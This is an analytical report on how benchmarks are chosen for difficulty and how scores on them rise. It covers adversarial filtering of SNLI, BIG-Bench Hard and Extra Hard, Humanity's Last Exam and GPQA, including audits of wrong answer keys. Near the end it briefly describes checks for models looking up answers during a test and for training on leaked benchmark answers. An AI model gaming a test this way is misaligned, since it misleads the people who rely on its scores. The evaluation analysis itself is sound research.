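Bowman, who also worked on the experiment with 18 filters, had already argued against using this kind of selection to fix saturated benchmarks. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that many language tests had stopped working because flawed systems scored as well as people, but they argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. A benchmark is valid if a higher score means a model is better at the whole task. Filtering can lower scores without making them a better measure of that ability.

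They worry partly about coverage, because a filter removes questions that test skills the filter model has already mastered, even if the task requires those skills. Suppose a reading test loses all its questions about simple word order because the filter model can answer them. A later model that confuses "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog" would lose no points for it.

Bowman and Dahl also warn that filtering rewards models for being different from the filter model even if they are no better, as with the algebra and geometry models in the earlier example. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the filter model's training data. RoBERTa's larger lead on the BERT-filtered version of SNLI is the sort of result they had in mind, though RoBERTa was also better on the unfiltered version.

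Le Bras and colleagues defend AFLite by arguing that many of the items it deleted were easy for the wrong reasons. As on Adversarial NLI, a model can often guess the answer to an SNLI item from the statement alone. RoBERTa scored 72.0% this way before filtering and 48.5% afterwards. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the filter did not remove all such clues. In their view, the old score of 92.6% exaggerated what the model could do, and the filtered datasets are "upgraded benchmarks".

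Their other main evidence comes from training RoBERTa on a third of SNLI, chosen by AFLite, and testing it on sets made to catch models that rely on superficial clues. On items where the statement reuses an unbroken run of words from the text but does not follow from it, accuracy rose from 28.2% with the full training set to 46.3% with the filtered third. On round 1 of Adversarial NLI, after further training on that benchmark's own data, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 65.1%. Most other results changed little.

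This is good evidence that AFLite finds useful *training* items for inference, but weaker evidence that the items it keeps make a good test, because examples can be good for training and still cover the task poorly. The benefit was also less general with images. On a set of unusual photographs, an image classifier scored 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset.

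Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons. The human score on SNLI fell by 10 points under the strongest filter, which is consistent with both the loss of such items and disagreement among annotators.

The best practical argument for filtering is that it saves money. Bowman and Dahl estimate that telling a model with 98% accuracy from one with 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as telling 80% from 81%. They put the cost of writing 500,000 items and having ten people label each at over a million dollars. Removing items that every model gets right makes a small test more sensitive at little cost, but the strength of the filter matters. The oldest filter spread the three systems' scores furthest apart on SNLI, while the strongest one left 18 models in a narrow band just above chance on MNLI.

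Bowman and Dahl would rather spend the money on larger tests, with experts adding items where coverage is thin. They suggest either dropping ambiguous items or asking models to predict how people's votes divide. Phang and colleagues are less opposed to filtering, which they think can work if done carefully. They suggest that using several filter models together might be fairer to competitors but would not stop disputed items from accumulating. They also advise test builders not to judge a test's difficulty by the filter model's score.

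## BIG-Bench Hard: a difficult subset solved in the paper that introduced it

BIG-Bench Hard, released in October 2022, selected whole tasks from an older benchmark, whereas Phang and colleagues filtered individual questions. It left out the tasks that models already did well. The paper that introduced it reported that existing models could beat the average person on most of the remaining tasks if the models wrote out their reasoning first.

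### From 209 tasks to 23

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks, from arithmetic to spotting sarcasm. Its 450 authors wanted tasks beyond the language models of the day. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when the BIG-Bench paper came out in 2022, the best models averaged below 20 on a scale where 100 means very good performance.

On many individual tasks, however, some model had already beaten the average score of the people who tried them. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues set those tasks aside to find out whether the rest were really beyond current models or whether researchers had been prompting the models badly. The wiki article *Big-Bench Hard* on systems-analysis.ru gives the number of tasks left after each step.

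| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (All tasks considered) | | 209 |
| More than three subtasks | 22 | 187 |
| Fewer than 103 examples | 57 | 130 |
| No human scores to compare with | 45 | 85 |
| No multiple-choice or exact-match scoring | 7 | 78 |
| Best earlier model beat the average human rater | 42 | 36 |
| Unsuitable on manual inspection | 13 | 23 |

The first four steps are practical. The fifth selects for difficulty, and it removed more than half of the remaining tasks. In the last step, Suzgun and colleagues dropped tasks that needed specialist knowledge, took too long to work through, were ambiguous or did not suit written reasoning. The dropped tasks included tracking the state of a chess game.

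The 23 remaining tasks contain 6,511 test questions. In one task, the model follows a list of directions and works out whether they lead back to the start. In another, it picks the funniest one-letter change to the name of a film or band.

### The same models with a different prompt

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples that show the working before the answer. The model imitates these examples on a new question, so it can split the problem into steps and use each written result in the next step instead of producing the answer at once.

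Suzgun and colleagues wrote three such examples for each task and compared the results with those from prompts whose examples gave only the answers. The table shows average scores for the largest model in each family, as listed by systems-analysis.ru. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and Codex is an OpenAI model trained largely on computer code.

| | Answer only | With written reasoning | Tasks above the average rater |
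|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 52.3% | 65.2% | 6, then 10 |
| InstructGPT | 51.8% | 68.4% | 4, then 15 |
| Codex | 56.6% | 73.9% | 5, then 17 |
| Average human rater | 67.7% | | |
| Best human rater | 94.4% | | |
| Random guessing | 25.7% | | |

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues reran Codex with both kinds of prompt in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). Their scores closely matched the published ones on every task except sorting words alphabetically. Averages differ a little between papers, partly because two of the tasks come in three sizes, which *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) counts as separate tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) lists PaLM at 62.0% and Codex at 73.7%.

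All three models beat the average rater on a few tasks without any written reasoning, even though tasks were included only if no earlier model had done so. Schaeffer and colleagues name PaLM among those earlier models, so better models probably don't fully explain this. The new prompts, which included instructions and listed the answer options, may have helped, as may luck on tasks where a model had only just missed the average rater's score. The effect resembles the rebound in the worked example, but it is smaller because the selection was by whole tasks. Written reasoning therefore added 12 tasks for Codex and 4 for PaLM, fewer than their totals of 17 and 10 suggest.

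### What the gain rules out

Codex's two scores come from the same model, so the 17-point gain involved no new training. Publishing BIG-Bench Hard cannot have caused the gain either, because the paper that defined the subset already reported it. The tasks were much easier for models when they could work through the steps than when the same models had to answer immediately.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Choosing benchmark tasks by their scores under ordinary prompting therefore partly selects for tasks on which that prompting works poorly. The resulting jump in scores resembles the one between equally good rivals in the algebra and geometry example, except that here both scores came from the same model, prompted differently.

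The pattern across tasks fits this account. Written reasoning raised Codex's average from 45.9% to 74.4% on the 11 tasks that a fixed procedure can solve, but only from 66.4% to 73.5% on the 12 that depend more on language or general knowledge. The largest gain was 60 points, on keeping track of objects as people swap them. Scores did not improve, or fell, on judging causes, recognising sarcasm and picking funny misspellings.

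The examples seem to have worked without teaching the models any valid logic. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote them with nonsensical steps but correct final answers. Given these, Codex did nearly as well on average as with valid examples, and better than with answers alone. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the original examples for at least three tasks, which Suzgun and colleagues confirmed. The models must have had most of the necessary skill beforehand.

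But a prompt can only bring out what a model can already do. *UL2* (2022) lists results for two sizes of Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions. Written reasoning raised the score of the 540-billion-parameter model from 57.9% to 66.3% and lowered that of the 62-billion-parameter model from 47.5% to 44.9%. The same prompts might not have helped the smaller models of two or three years earlier. So the jump in 2022 also depended on years of progress in training, which the answer-only scores had partly hidden.

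### How far the tasks favoured the method

The questions in BIG-Bench Hard were older than the subset itself. *Scaling Language Models*, the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, used about 60 BIG-Bench tasks in December 2021, including several that later entered BIG-Bench Hard. Developers had therefore had at least ten months to work on some of these questions when the subset was released, so the argument above does not rule out a release effect from BIG-Bench itself.

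Such an effect could have worked in two ways. First, BIG-Bench questions could have leaked into training data. That would have raised scores, but probably with both kinds of prompt, so a leak would not easily explain the difference between them. Second, BIG-Bench could have encouraged research on prompting. However, only two of the twelve test sets Wei and colleagues used for their method came from BIG-Bench, and their main example was mathematical word problems. BIG-Bench is therefore an unlikely source of the idea, though it may have helped show that the method worked more widely.

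More seriously, Suzgun and colleagues had reason to expect success. Four of them (Jason Wei, Quoc Le, Ed Chi and Denny Zhou) had also worked on the chain-of-thought paper, and both BIG-Bench tasks in that paper, on dates and on sports, ended up in BIG-Bench Hard. In the sports task, a model judges whether a statement about an athlete is plausible. Wei and colleagues report 95.4% for PaLM with written reasoning, against 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. Their comparison scores date from May 2022, so the result probably predates the subset. The selection rule relied on scores from the original BIG-Bench study, so a task could qualify as unsolved even if a model had already done very well on it.

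Removing 13 tasks by hand also favoured the method. If Suzgun and colleagues had kept them and written reasoning had failed on all 13, Codex would have beaten the average rater on 17 of 36 tasks (47%) instead of 17 of 23 (74%). Even in that worst case, 17 would be a large improvement on the 5 tasks where Codex beat the average rater without written reasoning. The choice of tasks can therefore exaggerate how widely the method helps, but it can't explain the gains on the tasks that remained.

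The average rater's score was also a modest standard. Raters worked for limited periods on samples of the questions, some instructions were hard to follow, and the format of some tasks changed during the rating. The best raters averaged 94.4%, about 20 points above Codex, so models still had plenty of room to improve. "Solved" here means that models passed the threshold used to select the tasks.

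### Later scores on BIG-Bench Hard

By May 2023, the highest score Fu and colleagues listed was 78.1%, for Google's PaLM 2, only about four points above Codex. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, ranks first on LLM Stats' score-tracking page, *BIG-Bench Hard*, with 93.1%.

Changing the prompt had therefore raised the best score by 17 points, and roughly two years of new models raised it by another 19. Comparing points overstates the prompt's relative effect, because points are harder to gain near the top. The odds of a correct answer rose 2.2-fold with the prompt and 4.8-fold with the later models. Even so, a chart of the best score over time would mix the two kinds of gain unless all the scores came from the same prompting method.

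General improvements in models probably explain much of the later rise. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analyzed results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that model size predicted performance so strongly that the abilities extracted by standard methods were largely stand-ins for size. BIG-Bench Hard may still have influenced how developers tested their models. Fu and colleagues chose it for a suite meant to encourage work on reasoning, and called it particularly suitable for testing chain-of-thought prompting. Their choice is evidence that BIG-Bench Hard helped make that method standard, but not that models improved faster as a result.

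As with HellaSwag, the time to saturation depends on the definition. Models passed the average human rater in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and they reached 80% some time between May 2023 and 2024. Neither result is enough to count as saturation under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, which ignores human scores and depends on whether the benchmark can still distinguish the top models.

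### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By 2025 the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks, so researchers built BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each task with a new one that tests similar skills. The old questions were short, averaging about 700 characters, and often needed only a few steps. Eight of the old tasks had just two possible answers, which made it easy to guess correctly, and some had patterns that a model could exploit without doing the intended reasoning. The new tasks have longer inputs, more steps, more possible answers and fewer such shortcuts.

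The builders selected for difficulty by changing the features that had made the old questions easy, rather than by searching a pool for questions that models fail. At release, the best general-purpose model averaged 23.9% across the new questions. The best reasoning model, trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 54.2%, about 30 points higher. Developers were by then training models to reason before answering, which in 2022 had been done by changing the prompt.

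The headline scores were lower still because they were harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst tasks. A model that scores 10% on one task and 90% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%, so the choice of average alone can make a benchmark look much harder. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* gives the best initial scores by this measure as 9.8% and 44.8%.

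Some low scores also reflect how researchers ran the models. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports ordinary averages of 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 19.1% for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. The scoring program could not find a final answer in 4% of Llama's replies and 58% of GPT-OSS's. Among the replies with a readable answer, Llama was right about 21% of the time and GPT-OSS about 46%. GPT-OSS's replies were typically nine times as long as Llama's, and the questions on which it gave a readable answer may have been the easier ones. But a higher length limit or a better method of extracting its answers might raise its score a lot without any change to the model.

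The highest score found is 74.4%, for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that led the nine results on LLM Stats' page in May 2026. Larger models would probably score higher. Google DeepMind's model documentation, *Gemma 4 31B*, does not specify the type of average, but it gives 19.3% for the older Gemma 3 27B, which is in the usual range for ordinary averages. If the 74.4% is an ordinary average, the best score rose about 20 points from the 54.2% at release and was still below 80% after more than a year.

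The documentation that shows the 55-point gap between the two Gemma models on the new benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, also shows large gains on other tests. The odds of a correct answer rose about 12-fold on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, 7-fold on GPQA Diamond and 31-fold on the 2026 questions of AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Gemma 4's pretraining data stop in January 2025, so they probably include few of the new benchmark's questions. Google could still have used the benchmark to tune the model later, but the gain on it does not stand out from the other two. Part of all three gains comes from letting the model reason at length before it answers, which Gemma 4 can do, whereas the scores for Gemma 3 are labelled "no think".

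## Humanity's Last Exam: questions admitted only if leading models failed

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Unlike BIG-Bench Extra Hard, HLE screened every candidate question against several leading models and excluded those the models could answer. Its 2,500 questions cover over a hundred subjects, including category theory and Biblical Hebrew. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

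Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), explain that leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad exam whose results developers often reported, so it was no longer very informative. They wanted HLE to be the last closed-ended academic test of such breadth. Dan Hendrycks, one of the senior authors, had already advised benchmark builders to remove whatever current systems can solve.

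### The admission procedure

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and graduate degree holders, wrote the questions. The submission system tested each question on GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. It also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. The three o1 models are reasoning models.

About three-quarters of the questions ask for an exact answer, such as a number or a name, and every model had to get these wrong. The rest are multiple-choice with at least five options. At most one model was allowed to answer each of these correctly, because one of several models will often guess the right option.

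The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers also selected for difficulty. Their second-round scoring guide marked down basic questions that the models happened to get wrong, along with any question that a model had answered correctly. The organisers published about 2,700 questions and kept others private. By April 2025 they had removed publicly reported errors and questions that a web search could easily answer, and added some replacements, which left 2,500.

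A prize pool of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers judged quality, but a question could win only if the models had failed it, so writers had good reason to keep adjusting their questions until the models failed. Phan and colleagues encouraged writers to adjust a question when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for example by adding more answer options.

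HLE therefore resembles Adversarial NLI, but it used up to six filter models instead of one. It also lacks an unfiltered pool, because the organisers did not publish the rejected questions. If every attempt had been a separate question, the filter would have removed 81% of them. This is only a rough estimate, because some attempts were presumably new versions of a question the filter had just rejected.

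### First scores and why they were above zero

The table shows the first scores on the finished benchmark.

| Model | Used as a filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

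Phan and colleagues write that these low scores are "partially by design", because they tried to exclude questions that existing models could answer when collecting the dataset. They also warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The simplest reason the filter models scored above zero is that a multiple-choice question could be admitted even if one of them answered it correctly. If exactly one model had answered each multiple-choice question correctly, and these correct answers had been split equally among the models, each would have scored about 4% on HLE as a whole. The four filter models in the table averaged 4.9%, so this rule could account for much of their score, though probably not for all of o1's.

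Chance also played a part. The o1 models always answer with some randomness, so they can fail a question on the first attempt and solve it on the second (the rebound from the worked example). Grading errors had a similar effect, because GPT-4o judged the answers during filtering and sometimes marked a correct one as wrong. The organisers therefore told reviewers to check that the models really had failed. Some questions also changed after the models had failed them. According to the reviewers' instructions, models often succeed once someone tidies up the mathematical notation or converts an image into text.

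Phan and colleagues chose to keep questions that a filter model answered correctly on a second attempt. HLE's published scores therefore come from fresh attempts, and its curve has no artificial zero like the one in Adversarial NLI.

HLE's filtering also doesn't seem to have disadvantaged the filter models much. Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 weren't used for filtering, but Grok 2 scored about as low as GPT-4o, a filter model, and R1 beat o1, another filter model, by only 0.7 points on the text questions. On the first round of Adversarial NLI, a model not used for filtering beat the filter model by 48 points. Using several filter models from three companies probably helped keep the gap small on HLE.

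The exception is o3-mini, which scored 13.4% on the text questions, compared with 7.8% for o1. Its lead came from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%), while it did worse than o1 on the humanities. OpenAI released o3-mini about a week after HLE came out, far too soon for the published questions to have helped build it. Their publication therefore cannot explain the rise of almost five points in the best text-only score, from R1's 8.5%.

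### Best scores from 2025 to late 2026

Scale AI itself runs models on HLE, without web search or other tools. Its leaderboards for April 2025 (Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025)) and August 2025 (Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*) give the early leading scores, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the latest. Two other pages give scores from between those dates. They are *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an article from March 2026, and *Humanity's Last Exam*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry with results for 1 May.

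| Date | Best score on the organisers' leaderboard, without tools |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8.0% |
| 1 April 2025 | 18.6% (text questions only) |
| 7 August 2025 | 25.3% |
| March 2026 | 38.3% |
| 1 May 2026 | 46.4% |
| After 17 September 2026 | 54.8% |

The first score is o1's. GPT-5 led in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in May.

Developers also test their own models, often with tools, and Anthropic's figures are the highest here. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a page, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, that restates them. Those for Claude Opus 4.8 come from *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*, and those for Claude Mythos 5 come from *System Card*, a Hacker News thread about Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

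| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 74.2% |

The last score, 74.2%, comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the model to 9 November. Fable 5.2 used tools and the highest effort setting, with its safeguards on. These safeguards pass many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker Claude models, so the score reflects a combination of models, and Fable 5.2 alone might have scored higher. The same table lists 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also with tools.

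Tools added between 5.5 and 8.1 points for the three models with both scores. With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, run code and work through up to three million tokens. Mixing runs with and without tools would therefore make progress look faster than it was. Switching between sources would do the same, because Mythos Preview's 56.8% without tools was already ten points above the best score on the organisers' leaderboard in May. Zoom, the video-calling company, keeps a separate board for runs with tools, the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, partly because of confusion about which score was the record.

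Outside tests roughly support Anthropic's figures, which include a score of 59.0% for Mythos 5. The tests used Fable 5, which is the same model with safeguards added. *Humanity's Last Exam*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports a score of 55.5% when Opus 4.8 answers the questions Fable 5 refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports 53%, with 9% of the questions refused. If those refusals were counted as wrong, Fable 5 got 58% of the remaining questions right, which is close to Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.

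### The forecast of 50% by the end of 2025

Phan and colleagues called it plausible that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025, citing how quickly models had saturated other benchmarks.

For runs without tools, this prediction was a few months too early. The best score on the organisers' leaderboard was 25.3% in August 2025 and 38.3% the following March. Mythos Preview's score, from around April 2026, is the first above 50% in the two tables. Phan and colleagues did not say whether tools were allowed.

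Still, Phan and colleagues came much closer than the HellaSwag forecast, which extended a line through the first scores. They looked at what had happened to earlier benchmarks, which is probably a better guide.

The best HLE score on the organisers' leaderboard has climbed fairly steadily, by 17 points in the first seven months and 29 over roughly the next year, or two to three points a month. In the worked example, steady growth in ability produced gains of 26 points in the first year after filtering and 31 in the second. Selection and steady improvement together can therefore produce a curve about as steep as HLE's, but the shape of that curve alone cannot show that ability grew steadily.

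More than 20 months after HLE's release, no model had reached 80%. HLE isn't saturated under Akhtar and colleagues' definition either, because the top score, 54.8%, was eight points above the second-best, and each score had a margin of error of about two points.

### How filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will not match the key, so the system records a failure and admits the question. A model that answers incorrectly will rarely match the key either, because it would have to make exactly the same mistake as the question's writer. The filter therefore admits nearly all questions with wrong answer keys but rejects most of the sound ones.

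The table follows 1,000 submitted questions, of which 30 have a wrong key. It assumes that all 30 survive.

| Sound questions the filter models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 30 | 3% |
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 80% | 194 | 30 | 13% |
| 95% | 49 | 30 | 38% |

The stronger the filter models, the worse this gets. If a wrongly keyed question always passes, a simple formula gives the result:

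share of wrong keys after filtering = share before filtering ÷ share of all questions that pass

About 13,000 of HLE's 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the model filter, so filtering could have multiplied the share of questions with wrong answer keys by as much as 5.4. At that factor, a 3% error rate among submissions would become 16% among the questions sent to reviewers. The real factor was probably smaller, because writers who retried a question added attempts without adding new questions.

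Human review could have reversed this, but the organisers did not ask reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. This was reasonable for 13,000 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, but it left the accuracy of the answer keys mostly to the question writers, who had money and co-authorship at stake. After release, the organisers paid the public to report errors until 21 March 2025 and hired students to solve a sample of questions in full.

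### What the audits found

In July 2025 four researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. Several experts looked at each question, and its original author could reply. The rate would have been 25% if they had flagged every question that even one expert objected to, a method they say is close to FutureHouse's.

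"Humanity's Last Exam" defends its stricter rule with cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer. Some answers also come from the question writer's own unpublished experiments, which an outsider can hardly check. Both are fair reasons to distrust a lone objector, but they also mean that nobody outside can confirm some of the answer keys.

Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set. The estimate comes from a sample of 200 questions, so the margin of error is about five percentage points.

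In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, and several models each tried to solve it eight times. Alibaba's reviewers then made the final decisions, passing 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and classing the other 689 as uncertain.

These figures do not mean that only 27% of HLE's answers are right. Over half of the error types Zhai and colleagues list concern the written solution that accompanies a question, which does not affect the score. The uncertain group also includes questions from fields where correctness is hard to check, even if nothing is wrong with them.

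The change in scores gives a better estimate of how many questions were faulty. Eight leading models averaged 7 to 10 points higher on HLE-Verified than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose text or official answer had been faulty. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, and both comparisons cover the same set, roughly a quarter of the questions had such a fault, with a possible range of 18% to 33%.

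This may be somewhat too high, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which could have biased the corrected answers towards what models tend to say. They report that experts always made the final decision, but an expert who has seen several models agree is not fully independent.

For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a September 2026 study of how well models can find errors in each other's reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed reliable physics questions. They closely reviewed 99 text-only questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. They dropped others because more than one answer was defensible. For example, one question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard.

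Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 questions and corrected the answers to 14 of them. On this cleaned set, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together got 65% right. With the original answers, the figure would probably have been about 12 points lower, assuming the models did as well on those 14 questions as on the rest.

### The ceiling and the measured speed

If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. If 25% of the questions are faulty, it would score about 75%, and Fable 5.2's 74.2% would already be at the limit. Neither limit is exact, because a model can still match the key on an ambiguous question by choosing the interpretation its writer intended.

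Wrong answer keys make progress look slower, the opposite of what difficulty selection does. If they cap scores at 85%, a model's score is 85% of its success rate on the questions with correct keys. The rise from 8.0% to 54.8% on the organisers' leaderboard would then correspond to a rise from about 9% to 64% on those questions, a gain of 55 points rather than 47.

Wrong answer keys lower scores more as models improve. They take between one and two points off a model's score at o1's level, but about 13 at Fable 5.2's level. The curve will therefore flatten near the top even if models keep improving at the same pace. A benchmark with so many faulty questions could also appear to take longer to saturate than others. To reach 80% on HLE, a model would have to solve 94% of the sound questions, and reaching 90% would be impossible.

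On 17 September 2026 the organisers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the benchmark that they update with corrections. Scale Labs describes it as a benchmark for researchers to move to when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set, which is another round of difficulty selection. The harder questions will tend to lower a model's score, though the corrected answer keys should raise it. Removing easy questions also raises the share of wrong keys again, unless the new questions have unusually reliable answers.

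There is now also a shorter version, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis uses it in its current index of model intelligence. Scores on these versions cannot extend the original benchmark's score curve unless someone also runs the older models on them.

### Selection, better models and targeted effort

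Selection explains much of why HLE's first scores were so low. How much is uncertain, because the questions would have been difficult anyway. Graduate-level experts wrote most of them, as with GPQA, whose builders relied on people to judge difficulty. The rejected attempts suggest that the filter mattered a great deal, since the models could answer most of the questions that experts first thought might be too hard for them.

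The first scores already came from fresh attempts, so most of the later rise is not a rebound from chance failures during question selection. Filtering can exaggerate the improvement, but scores could not have risen from 8% to over 50% unless newer models could solve questions that earlier ones reliably failed.

Training models to reason is an obvious cause of the rise in scores. HLE's filter already included three reasoning models, so the benefit must have come from better reasoning training and not just from its introduction. The early jump with o3-mini fits this, as it was largest in mathematics and physics, where long chains of steps matter most. Tools explain a smaller part of the rise. The organisers removed questions that the search-equipped models of early 2025 could answer and that people confirmed were easy to find online. The search tools of the time were of little use on the remaining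 questions, but better search tools now add several points.

Developers could also have tuned their models for HLE or trained on leaked answers, because the questions have been public since January 2025. The organisers kept a private set to test for this. If a model scored much higher on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, leakage or tuning would be the likely reason. Scale Labs still reports no results on the private set, so the best available test remains unused. The test has a drawback, since the organisers must send the secret questions to the company that operates the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, declined to test Claude Fable 5 on its private questions because Anthropic would have retained them.

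When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on HLE with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark, had another Claude model read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up an answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions guard against answers found during the test, but not against answers in the training data.

The wrong answer keys provide an indirect test for memorisation. A model that had memorised HLE's published answers would repeat the wrong ones, so its score on those questions would fall when the key was corrected. Zhai and colleagues found that scores on the faulty questions rose by 30 to 40 points after correction. The eight models they tested thus seem to have worked out many of the answers, and memorisation cannot have been the main source of their scores. The evidence is weaker where the correction changed the question as well as the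 answer, and it doesn't cover models released since.

If developers had concentrated on HLE, its scores should also have improved faster than those on other tests. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 allows a rough comparison with Fable 5.1. The score on HLE with tools rose from 65.6% to 74.2%, a 1.5-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The table has 13 other percentage scores for both versions (or for the Mythos versions of the same models), and the odds rose by a larger factor on 12 of them, though only barely on one. The increase was 1.8-fold on FrontierSWE, a programming test, and 3.4-fold on reading charts. Errors in HLE's answer key probably limited its gain. If they cap the score at 85%, the odds on the correctly keyed questions about doubled, which is near the middle of the range for the other tests.

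HLE does not stand out in the one recent comparison available, though it probably would if developers had put special effort into it. The comparison covers only one update from one company, and Anthropic chose which tests to list. It also cannot rule out that HLE sped up work on reasoning in general, because that would have raised scores on the other tests too.

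## GPQA and FrontierMath: difficulty set by experts

Models helped decide which questions were included in Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA and FrontierMath are also very hard, but their builders relied mainly on experts to judge difficulty and, with one partial exception, did not use models' answers to select questions. The two benchmarks therefore show how scores can rise when builders choose a hard task without filtering its questions by models' answers.

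### How GPQA's builders chose questions

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They built it for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so they wanted answers that experts could confirm but other capable people could not find.

A specialist wrote each GPQA question, and two other specialists in the same field tried to answer it. Three people with advanced training in other fields then tried, spending over half an hour on average. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants. Question writers earned bonuses when the specialists succeeded and the outsiders failed.

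According to LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, specialists scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. Non-specialists scored 34%, and the best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%. Guessing would score 25%.

Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Each question qualified only if both specialists got it right (or conceded a clear mistake) and most of the outsiders got it wrong. LabIndex gives the specialists' accuracy on this subset as 81.3%. That figure is too high as a human baseline, because the same answers were used to select the questions.

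In 2024, OpenAI had other people with PhDs answer the Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. *GPQA*, a page in a UK government library of AI tests, wrongly attributes this figure to the original paper. Regression to the mean predicts a drop like the 12 points between the first group and this one, though the two groups may also have differed. Selecting questions by people's answers distorts those people's scores, just as filtering questions by a model's answers distorts that model's score.

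### GPQA's rise to saturation

The largest jump came with reasoning models. OpenAI reported 77% on Diamond for o1 in September 2024 and 88% for its successor, o3, that December. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that GPQA wasn't really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after release, whereas o1 had completely saturated some mathematics benchmarks. The UK library's December 2025 figure of 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro fits that date.

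By September 2026 the benchmark could hardly separate the best models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists six models with scores between 92.6% and 96.0%. With 198 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models (*GPQA Diamond*).

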